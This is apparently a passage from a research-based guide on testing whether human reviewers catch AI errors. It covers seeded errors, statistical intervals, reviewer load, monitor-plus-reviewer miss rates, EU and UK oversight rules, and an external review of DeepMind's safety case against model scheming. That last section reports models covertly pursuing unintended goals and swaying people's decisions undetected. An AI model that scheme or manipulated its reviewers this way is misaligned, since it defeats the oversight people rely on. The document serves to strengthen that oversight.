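Giving each reviewer more seeds helps only up to a point, because one reviewer's results can never carry more information than 1/ρ independent results. This limit can be severe for AI reviewers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that when language models judged the same item ten times, the ten ratings carried only as much information as one or two independent ones.

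With six human reviewers and a correlation of 0.1, a test can provide no more information than 60 independent results, however many letters they review. The 140 seeded letters, about 23 per reviewer, provide as much as 43 independent results. In the earlier example, the team caught 94 of the 140, or 67%. If the results were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 59% to 75%, which rules out the claimed 80%. Allowing for the correlation widens the interval to roughly 53% to 81%, so 80% remains plausible.

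The right interval depends on whom the claim covers. The narrower one suits a claim about these six reviewers only, since their differences are part of what the company measured. The wider one suits a claim that also covers people the company may hire next year, who could be better or worse. *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction for test questions. An AI model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions is less uncertain than its accuracy on all similar questions.

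Seeded errors are also a sample. The silent defects in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues came from only six tasks, and their pilot hadn't shown how much catch rates would vary between them. The overall catch rate of 39% therefore describes those six defects much better than it describes silent defects in general.

Ignoring these correlations can make weak evidence look strong. Dissanayake and colleagues compared silent defects that came directly after a visible failure with those separated from the failure by a correct task. Treating every result as independent gave a p-value of 0.023, but treating each participant as a unit gave 0.046, which is barely significant.

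### Using the same reviewers twice

Few companies have 38 reviewers to divide between a calm group and a loaded one. Testing the same people in both conditions requires far fewer, because each reviewer's skill affects both catch rates and mostly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. If load lowers everyone's catch rate by the same amount, the requirement falls to 100 × (1 − 0.1) = 90 seeds per condition, which six reviewers could cover with 15 seeds each. At the letters company's rate of seven seeds a day, the 180 seeds for both conditions would take 26 working days.

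Half of the reviewers should start with the calm condition and half with the loaded one. The company needs two equally difficult sets of errors, so that the set one half reviews in calm conditions is the set the other half reviews under load. Nobody should see any results until the end, since participants in the coding experiment did much better after seeing theirs.

This design is weaker if some reviewers cope with load far better than others. The differences between reviewers then no longer cancel, and six people are too few to show how other reviewers would cope.

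### Enough errors without making them common

It is hard to seed 100 errors quickly when real errors are rare. Suppose a team reviews 240 items a day and 0.1% of them naturally contain an error, or about one every four days. Seeding errors in another 1% adds 2.4 a day, so reaching 100 takes 42 working days. Even at that rate, reviewers encounter errors about eleven times as often as usual, which may make them more alert.

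| Seeding rate | Seeds per day | Working days for 100 seeds | Errors compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.24 | 417 | 2 times |
| 0.5% | 1.2 | 84 | 6 times |
| 1% | 2.4 | 42 | 11 times |
| 5% | 12 | 9 | 51 times |

The trade-off follows a simple rule:

days × (multiple of the normal error rate − 1) = seeds needed / natural errors per day

For this team, the right-hand side is 100 / 0.24, or about 417. Halving the length of the test therefore doubles the extra errors that reviewers meet each day.

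A longer test is the most direct solution, but 417 working days is more than a year and a half. By then the company will probably have changed the AI, some of its reviewers and the work itself, so the result would apply to conditions that no longer exist. This approach is more practical with higher volume. Ten similar teams, each seeding 0.1%, would reach 100 seeds in 42 days while only doubling the error rate.

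Another option is to test at several base rates and extend the trend down to the natural rate. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors when 4% of items are faulty and 70% when 1% are. A straight line through these points predicts a catch rate of 67% at a base rate of 0.1%. If the catch rate instead falls by the same amount each time the base rate halves, the prediction is 53%. Adding a test at 2% would hardly help to choose between the two trends, since they predict 73% and 75% there, and telling those apart would take at least 5,000 seeds.

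Published research doesn't settle which trend to use. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the criterion shift grew roughly linearly with the gap in target frequency. Each extra percentage point added about 0.05 standard deviations, so a drop from 1% to 0.1% should hardly matter. But few of the experiments had targets in less than 1% of trials. The phone game described earlier, in which players missed most of the rarest items, suggests a much steeper fall in detection.

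The option that takes the fewest resources is to seed errors at 1% and treat the result as an upper bound on the catch rate in normal work. This assumes that people miss more errors when errors are rarer. Most visual search evidence supports that assumption, but some experiments on judgement without feedback found no such effect or the reverse. For the upper bound to hold, the seeded errors must also be no harder to spot than real ones.

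An upper bound on the catch rate can show that a claimed rate is too high, but it can't confirm the claim. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors when errors are eleven times as common as usual, the 95% interval runs from 50% to 70%, so they almost certainly don't catch 80% in normal work. If they catch 95 of 100, the company still doesn't know whether they would catch 80% of errors that appear once every four days. Most teams with rare errors probably can't get more than an upper bound, and they should describe their result as one.

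### What to score

The overall catch rate should come with separate rates for each type and severity of error. In the letters test, 35 of the 140 seeds contain another customer's personal details, the only critical error on the list. Even if reviewers catch all 35, the company can only say that they miss less than about 8% of such errors. To claim less than 5%, it should plant at least 59, even if that means planting fewer wrong refunds.

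Differences in catch rates between error types also call for caution. The teaching experts studied by Dong and colleagues caught 51% of the planted scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. But there were only 9 generous errors and 17 harsh ones, so a few unusually easy or difficult errors could account for the gap.

The sound items used to measure false alarms should reach reviewers under the same load as the seeded errors. A higher catch rate is less impressive if reviewers have also begun stopping twice as many good letters. Sensitivity (d') can separate better detection from a greater tendency to stop letters, but a perfect score makes it infinite. Caruso and colleagues replace a catch rate of 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of faulty items. A reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 is then scored as catching 97.5%, and one who catches 100 out of 100 as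 catching 99.5%. This alone makes d' about 0.6 higher in the larger test, so the calm and loaded conditions should have the same number of faulty items.

The company should also record whether a reviewer noticed an error but didn't act on it. If a reviewer writes "check this amount?" and then approves the letter, the catch rate should count that as a miss, because the customer still gets the wrong refund. But that reviewer might need an easier way to hold a letter, while one who never noticed the amount may need more time or a better screen.

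Recording these steps can also reveal changes that don't appear in activity logs. In the coding experiment, participants did some extra checking on 92% of silent-defect tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share of these tasks in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%.

To measure time to decision, the company should record both active time, which is how long someone worked on an item, and the time from arrival to decision, which shows whether a catch came soon enough to prevent harm. The company also has to decide how to count seeds that nobody reaches. Suppose reviewers stop 60 of 100 seeded actions and approve 20, and the other 20 go ahead automatically after an hour. The catch rate is 75% of the actions reviewers decided on but 60% of all the seeded actions, and the lower figure is the one that matters for safety. If unreached items wait in the queue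 instead, as letters do, the company should report them separately as delayed.

Individual catch rates can show large differences between reviewers, but 23 seeds per reviewer are too few to rank them. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining data over time, using a large and representative set of threats, and allowing for how difficult each one is. Otherwise a screener who happens to get harder images will look worse.

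### Catch rate against load

An average across a whole test can hide the hours when review fails. Suppose each letters reviewer gets 20 letters an hour for four-fifths of the working day and 40 an hour for the rest, and catches 90% of errors in the quieter hours and 50% in the busy ones. If software spreads the seeded errors evenly over the day, the average catch rate is 82%, and the claim of 80% seems to hold.

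The average is misleading in two ways. First, busy hours take up a fifth of the day but contain a third of the letters. If errors are equally common in busy and calm hours, the team catches about 77% of them, which is below the claimed rate. Second, a single average doesn't show that half of the faulty letters that arrive in a busy hour get through. To get the overall rate right, the company should plant seeds in proportion to the number of letters, or reweight the results afterwards.

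To show how performance changes, the company can fit a curve. Logistic regression is a common choice because its predictions always stay between 0% and 100%:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a − bL

Here p is the catch rate, L is the number of letters per reviewer per hour, and b shows how quickly p falls as L rises. In the example, a is about 4.39 and b about 0.11. The predicted catch rate is 84% at 25 letters an hour, 75% at 30 and 63% at 35. It falls to 80% at about 27.

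With data at only two loads, the curve between them is a guess. Reviewers might hold steady at 90% until 35 letters an hour and then start skipping whole letters. A smooth curve would then set the limit too low, and it could set it too high if the drop came at 22. The company therefore needs seeds at several loads in between, and it should look at the catch rate in each range before fitting a curve. With 50 seeds in a range, a catch rate of 75% is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. The curve also can't show what happens above the highest load tested.

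Arrivals per hour and queue length are better measures of load than decisions per hour, because they depend less on how reviewers respond to pressure. Reviewers who skim make many decisions per hour even on a quiet day. The analysis should also include time since the last break and allow its effect to grow with load, because in the airport study described earlier, detection fell over a session only when the load was high.

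Regression can also allow for differences between reviewers and between errors. *New Report* recommends mixed models, which here would give each reviewer and each seeded error its own adjustment. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) uses this approach for ratings of conversations, adjusting for each rater and each conversation. To separate differences between reviewers from differences between seeded errors, several reviewers must see the same error, which increases the risk that they'll mention it to each other. According to NIST, mixed models can give narrower intervals than simple averages, but they rely on more assumptions. With six reviewers, the company would have little data for checking those assumptions.

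### The end-to-end miss rate

When a monitor chooses what reviewers see, their catch rate covers only part of the system. The end-to-end miss rate covers both stages:

end-to-end miss rate = 1 − (share the monitor escalates × share of those that reviewers catch)

If the monitor escalates 80% of errors and reviewers catch 95% of those, the system catches 76% and lets 24% through. If load cuts the reviewers' catch rate to 70%, the system catches 56% and lets 44% through. Even with perfect reviewers, the system would let 20% through.

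Making the monitor more sensitive can raise the end-to-end miss rate. Suppose the company adjusts it to escalate 90% of errors, but this also doubles the number of false alarms, and the extra work cuts the reviewers' catch rate from 95% to 70%. The end-to-end miss rate then rises from 24% to 37%, even though a test of the monitor alone would have shown an improvement.

Some systems have more stages. At Anthropic, according to Pistillo and colleagues, software filters the flagged transcripts before people read any, so the calculation needs a third factor. If a monitor flagged 80% of errors, the filter passed half of those to reviewers, and reviewers caught 95% of the errors they saw, 62% of all errors would be missed.

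The multiplication is correct only if the reviewers' rate comes from errors that the monitor escalates, which may be easier or harder for people to spot than other errors. Planting errors at the start avoids this problem. If 76 of 100 planted errors are caught, the 95% interval for the end-to-end miss rate runs from 16% to 34%. But only about 80 of the 100 would reach the reviewers, so a company that also wants 100 results for the reviewers would need to plant about 125.

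### Results that are easy to misread

One strong reviewer can raise a team's average considerably. If one person handles half of the seeded errors and catches 95% of them, while the others catch 65% of the rest, the team's rate is 80%. It will fall to 65% when that person goes on holiday. Reporting the rate with each reviewer left out in turn would show how much the team depends on any one person.

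Seeded errors that are easy to recognise as fake can inflate the catch rate. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that the fake threats inserted into X-ray images at airports sometimes look unrealistic because of visual flaws or implausible scenarios. Suppose 25 of 100 seeded errors have similar flaws and reviewers catch all of them, along with 50 of the other 75. The reported catch rate is 75%, but the rate for errors without those flaws is 67%.

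A stable average can also hide two opposite changes. In the coding experiment, people caught about the same share of silent defects overall before and after a visible failure, but the share appeared to drop when a correct task came between the failure and the defect.

A company that tests every month may report only its best result. A team that misses 5% of errors has about a 5% chance of catching all 59 errors in a test, but a 39% chance of doing so at least once in ten monthly tests. A perfect score is therefore convincing only if the company also publishes the other nine results.

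## Deciding how much a safety claim may rely on reviewers

The letters company hoped to claim that its reviewers stop at least 80% of serious errors. In the test, they stopped 94 of 140 seeded letters, or 67%. The company now has to decide what it can say about human review to customers, regulators and its own board.

### A claim with limits

To be safe, the company should publish the lower end of the plausible range rather than 67%, because another test of the same people might easily have given 62%. The lower limit at 95% confidence is 60%, because if the six reviewers' true catch rate were below that, they would have had less than a 5% chance of stopping 94 or more.

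This limit protects only against bad luck in the sample. If the AI's real errors are harder to spot than the seeded ones, as in the earlier example, the best estimate for real work is 57.5%, which is already below the supposedly cautious 60%. To find the lower limit for the real mix, the company adds up the variances of the catch rates for obvious, intermediate and subtle errors, each weighted by the square of its share of real errors:

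0.2² × (0.95 × 0.05)/40 + 0.3² × (0.70 × 0.30)/60 + 0.5² × (0.35 × 0.65)/40 ≈ 0.00178

The square root is about 0.042. Subtracting 1.645 times this from 0.575 gives a lower limit of just over 50%. The company could then write:

> Our six current reviewers stop at least 50% of letters that contain a wrong refund, a promise that breaks policy, a missing appeal deadline or another customer's details (95% confidence). This applies when each reviewer has up to 120 letters and six working hours a day, the AI model and review screen are the current ones, and about 3% of letters contain such an error.

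The tested volume and hours are upper limits on the work a result covers, and the tested error rate is a lower limit. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rarer, so a result at 3% doesn't automatically cover work at 0.1%. The letters team's natural rate of 2% is also slightly below the tested rate, though the difference is probably small.

The claim also covers the four kinds of error together, so it would be wrong to quote it for leaks of personal details alone.

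At 14 faulty letters a day, a 50% catch rate means that about seven still reach customers. The board may find that unacceptable, but it can at least see what it is accepting. The following claim hides it:

> Trained staff review every letter and catch 95% of AI errors, so customers can rely on what we send.

The 95% rate is only for obvious errors. The claim also gives no volume, so it would apply equally to a quiet day and a day with 240 letters per reviewer. Even if the rate were right, three or four faulty letters would still go out each week, so the conclusion wouldn't follow.

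A reviewer's objection also has to change what happens next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, where an action remains possible after a reviewer rejects it, from a gate that blocks the action. If the letters system sends rejected drafts anyway after a day, the catch rate is weak evidence of safety. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

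### When two layers miss the same errors

Suppose the company adds a software check that reads every letter. The software misses 10% of errors, and reviewers who also read every letter miss 20%. We can multiply these rates to conclude that 2% of errors get past both only if reviewers are as likely to catch the errors the software misses as they are to catch any others.

That is correct only if the two layers fail independently. Suppose neither the software nor the reviewers can spot the hardest 10% of errors. The software catches all the others, but the reviewers miss another 10%. Their separate miss rates are still 10% and 20%, but 10% of errors get past both, because the reviewers catch nothing that the software misses.

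The general formula for two layers with miss rates a and b is

share missed by both = ab + φ√[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)]

where φ is the correlation between their misses. With 10% and 20%, this becomes 2% + 12% × φ. A correlation of 0.25, which sounds modest, raises the share missed by both from 2% to 5%. The highest possible correlation for these two rates is about 0.67, which gives the full 10%. The layers could also do better than 2%, if each tends to catch what the other misses.

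*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, October 2026) applies this reasoning to doctors who use a language model as a second opinion. In its invented example, a hospital checks 1,000 cases. Only the doctor is wrong in 8% of them, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The doctor's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The overlap in the example is 2.1 times that, although the correlation is only about 0.10.

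They propose that a hospital measure this overlap on its own cases before adopting a model. Doctors would record their diagnosis before seeing the model's, and experts would score both against the right answer. In the example, the hospital rejects the model if the overlap is more than 1.2 times what would be expected if their errors were independent, and it needs more cases if the confidence interval includes that threshold. Even a doctor and model with independent errors would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases, and 60% with 20,000.

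Most companies therefore can't show that their layers fail independently. They could reasonably assume some overlap in failures by default, and experience outside medicine supports this. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software. Across a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicted. One reason may be that some inputs are harder for everyone.

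People and AI may share fewer errors than two AI models do. Amoei and colleagues describe a comparison on 2,133 medical cases in which doctors' errors differed from models' errors more than the models' errors differed from each other. This supports keeping a person as one of the layers. But the independence can disappear once one side sees the other's answer. In a trial they cite, the model listed all of the doctor's suggested diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. In another trial they cite, doctors who saw incorrect AI recommendations were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate, despite 20 hours of training in using AI.

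A reviewer who starts from the AI's draft and a software summary is in the second position. Companies can plant errors at the start and measure the end-to-end miss rate, so they don't have to guess at the correlation. If they only have separate results for each layer, the cautious figure is the better layer's miss rate, here 10%.

### How other industries limit credit for people

Engineers at chemical plants have long had to decide how much a safety calculation may rely on a person. In layer-of-protection analysis, they estimate how often something starts to go wrong, then multiply by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. If a tank starts to overfill once every ten years, and the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, the engineers expect a spill once a century.

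The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, set out the method in a 2001 handbook. In common practice, an operator's response to an alarm can reduce the estimated risk by at most a factor of ten, however good the operator's record is. The response counts only if the operator has a clear signal, a simple action to take and enough time, often at least ten minutes. It also doesn't count if the alarm depends on the sensor whose failure caused the problem. Some guidance allows a larger reduction when the operator has much longer to act.

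A similar ceiling for AI review would stop any company from claiming a catch rate above 90%. Even 90% looks too high for most of this work, because no alarm alerts a reviewer when a letter is missing a deadline, and the people in Yan's experiment took about eight seconds to approve or refuse each agent action.

Nuclear plants and other high-hazard industries use methods that adjust an estimated error rate to the conditions. In HEART, which the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams developed in the 1980s, an analyst picks a base rate for the type of task and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely:

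error rate = base rate × [1 + (m₁ − 1)a₁] × [1 + (m₂ − 1)a₂] × …

Here m is the largest effect a condition can have, and a, from 0 to 1, is the analyst's judgement of how strongly it applies. A routine, well-practised task has a base error rate of 2%. A shortage of time to detect and correct errors has an m of 11, so at half strength it raises the error rate to 0.02 × (1 + 10 × 0.5), or 12%. Long periods of monotonous work have a much smaller effect, multiplying the error rate by 1.1 for the first half-hour and 1.05 for each hour after that. This fits the studies of radiologists and screeners fairly well, since a fast pace seemed to do more harm than a long session.

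SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, works in much the same way. Its base error rate for diagnosing a problem is 1%. The method raises this rate to 10% if time is barely adequate and to 100% if time is inadequate.

Critics object that many of these multipliers rest on expert judgement, and that multiplying them assumes each condition acts separately. HEART can produce an error rate above 100%. The estimates are also rough. When Kirwan and colleagues tested HEART and two similar methods in 1997, about 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true error rate. If the true rate is 3%, an estimate within a factor of ten could be anywhere from 0.3% to 30%.

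The multipliers are even less suitable for AI review, where the starting miss rate is high. A reviewer who misses 33% of errors can't miss ten times as many. In the small experiment with CT scans, reading about twice as fast raised major misses by a factor of only 2.7. Companies can adopt the general rule of giving people less credit when they have less time, but they should measure the size of the effect themselves.

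### Reviewing fewer items can catch more errors

A load test gives an operating limit, which is the highest volume and longest session for which a company can claim the measured catch rate. The company should use this limit to decide how many items reach the reviewers.

Suppose a monitor flags 300 items a day, 10 of which contain errors. Reviewers who look at all 300 catch 50% of the errors, or five a day. The monitor also ranks the items by risk, and the riskiest 100 contain eight of the ten errors. If reviewers look at only those 100 and catch 90% of the errors in them, they catch an average of 7.2 a day. That is more than five, even though they miss the two errors in the other 200 items.

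The result depends on the ranking, because the top 100 items must contain at least 5.6 of the 10 errors to break even. If the monitor ranked items at random, the top 100 would contain only 3.3 errors, and the reviewers would catch three. The company therefore needs to keep checking the ranking by slowly rereading a random sample of the items below the cutoff. Rereading 20 a day would find about one error every five days, so the company could take weeks to notice that the ranking was failing.

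The company also has to decide what happens to the other 200 items. Letting them through might be fine if they are letters with clumsy wording. If they are actions that could delete a customer's data, blocking them until someone can review them would be safer. If one of the two unreviewed errors is far worse than the rest, catching more errors could still lead to more harm.

Turan (2026) simulates this trade-off in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. An AI guard scores 125 actions proposed by coding agents and either lets each one run or sends it to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points with every review, to a minimum of 20%.

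| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending everything to the reviewer is less safe than sending about two-thirds. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real people, and a reviewer who tires this way will almost inevitably do worse with too many items. The assumed decline is also very steep. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches the minimum by the 65th action, whereas the English mammogram readers showed no significant fall in cancer detection across 200 women. The simulated reviewer also never recovers by taking a break. The simulation shows that more review can be less safe, but a company would need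 its own load test to find where that begins.

### What the rules ask for

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

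These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission is due to issue guidelines on applying Article 14, which could clarify what counts as effective oversight.

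Without a measurable standard, the duty may be hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, an overseer who is aware of automation bias may still have only three minutes to review each letter.

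For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to uses such as law enforcement where the law considers it disproportionate. Separate checks stop one person from copying the other, but both may still make the same mistake about a blurred photograph.

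In the UK, the quality of human review can decide which rules apply. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, from the ICO, the country's data protection regulator, explains that the special rules on automated decisions cover significant decisions about a person made without meaningful human involvement. Since February 2026, people affected by such decisions have had the right to be told about them, make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). These safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even when AI strongly influences the result. An organisation that overstates what its reviewers do could therefore deny people rights they should have.

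According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, the regulator's draft guidance states that meaningful involvement requires a reviewer to look at the decision while it can still change, have the power to alter it, understand the system's limits and risks, and consider the relevant data. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* adds that ad hoc spot checks aren't enough. If a team facing a backlog approves a quarter of its decisions unread, the unread decisions probably count as automated, whatever the organisation's policy.

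The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as a draft under consultation, and a report the regulator published in November still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently. A load test could help an organisation show that its reviewers really examine decisions, although a low catch rate for subtle errors wouldn't by itself make their involvement meaningless.

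Pistillo and colleagues propose that a US government centre set a standard under which companies developing the most capable AI disclose the share of seeded flaws that get past both monitors and people. For major decisions reserved for humans, such as whether to release a model, companies would also report how often people reject deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents. Outsiders would check the results.

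Of these rules and proposals, only this one calls for a measured miss rate. But a company could meet it with an easy test in a quiet week, so the disclosure should also include the test's volume, base rate and kinds of flaw. Because few proposals to release a model come up each year, it would be hard to seed enough flawed ones without the decision-makers noticing.

### A safety case that relied on oversight

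A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It argued partly that ordinary oversight at a company stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. A scheming AI under similar oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini wasn't.

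Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, argue that the safety case's reliance on human oversight is unjustified. The safety case doesn't specify who reviews the AI's work, how quickly they can intervene or who has the authority to stop it. It also offers little evidence that ordinary oversight works as well as it assumes. Harmful code can get past oversight without any stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after deploying faulty code, and in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

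They add that AI is harder to oversee than an employee because it works faster, many copies can make the same mistake, and it can produce more than people can realistically review. Companies also have an incentive to relax their checks, and reviewers are subject to automation bias, fatigue and time pressure. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without being detected 35% to 56% of the time.

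The accidents at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike show that ordinary controls can fail badly, but they don't show how often reviewers would miss sabotage by an AI. Barrett and colleagues accept that they have shown only that the safety case doesn't rule out severe harm, not that such harm will occur. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model or meant it as research.

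One of their suggested repairs is to limit the argument to a specific environment with specific oversight, and to stop relying on it if that oversight isn't in place. The letters company's bounded claim is limited in the same way. A load test could supply the missing evidence about the reviewers.

For the worst harms, though, such a test can provide only limited support for a safety claim. Barrett and colleagues write that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing that reviewers miss no more than one error in a billion would require them to catch three billion seeded errors without a single miss. A safety claim about these harms therefore has to rest mainly on other safeguards, such as limiting what the AI can do.

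### When to test again

Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case state how long it is valid and which changes would invalidate it. Amoei and colleagues also want a new audit after any significant change to the model. The same reasoning applies to a catch rate.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer apply | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New AI model | Its errors may be rarer or harder to spot | Every kind of error, using mistakes from the new model |
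| Higher volume | Reviewers have less time per item | The catch rate at the new volume |
| New staff | The result covered only the people tested | The new reviewers as a group |
| Changed screen | It may reveal some errors and hide others | The kinds of error that the change affects |

A better model can make reviewers worse at catching its errors. Suppose an update halves the number of faulty letters from 14 to 7 a day, but the remaining errors are subtle and the catch rate drops from 57.5% to 30%. About five faulty letters a day now reach customers instead of six. The service has improved slightly, but the claim that reviewers catch at least half of the errors is no longer true.

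Some changes happen too gradually to trigger a retest, such as reviewers coming to trust the AI. To catch these, the company could keep seeding two letters a day after the main test. If reviewers caught 20 or fewer of the 40 seeds in a month, that would be a good reason to investigate, because the chance of such a result is only about 2% if the catch rate is still 67%, but almost 80% if it has fallen to 45%.

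### After a failed test

The right response depends on where the misses occurred. If reviewers do well up to 80 letters a day and worse beyond that, the company should limit each reviewer to 80. Handling 720 letters a day would then take nine reviewers instead of six, unless the company sends some low-risk letters without review.

If the misses are mostly of one kind, another check may be cheaper. Software can easily confirm that a letter contains an appeal deadline, even if it can't assess the tone. The new check should target what the reviewers miss, because a second reviewer with the same screen and three minutes may well overlook the same things.

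If neither is practical, the company can narrow the claim. It might state the measured rate at which reviewers catch wrong refunds and claim nothing about missing deadlines. This is better than an inflated claim, but it doesn't protect customers, so the company still has to decide whether the AI should write letters that need a deadline.

The company should stop citing the old figure while it works on a fix. It may also need to slow down or pause the riskiest work, especially if reviewers were the only safeguard.

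### Whether the tests cost too much

The obvious objection is that testing takes too much time. Preparing and reading the seeded letters takes about 100 hours, about a seventh of the team's reviewing time for the month. Preparing two seeded letters a day afterwards takes another 80 minutes. A company that changes its AI model every few weeks might barely finish one test before it needs the next.

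A much smaller test can often show that a claim is false. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 73%, which rules out a catch rate of 80%. Preparing 20 letters takes about 13 hours. The full test is worth running mainly when reviewers do well on the small one and something important depends on the result.

The objection is stronger when errors are so rare that a realistic test would take more than a year. Such a team can keep its reviewers, who will probably catch some errors, but it shouldn't estimate what share they catch. Its safety claim would have to rest on measures that are easier to verify, such as making the AI's actions reversible or restricting its access to files and payments.

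Testing can also put a company at a competitive disadvantage. If it publishes a tested rate of 50%, it may look worse than a rival that says "humans review everything" and has never checked. Disclosure rules like the one Pistillo and colleagues propose would reduce that disadvantage by requiring both companies to publish a result.
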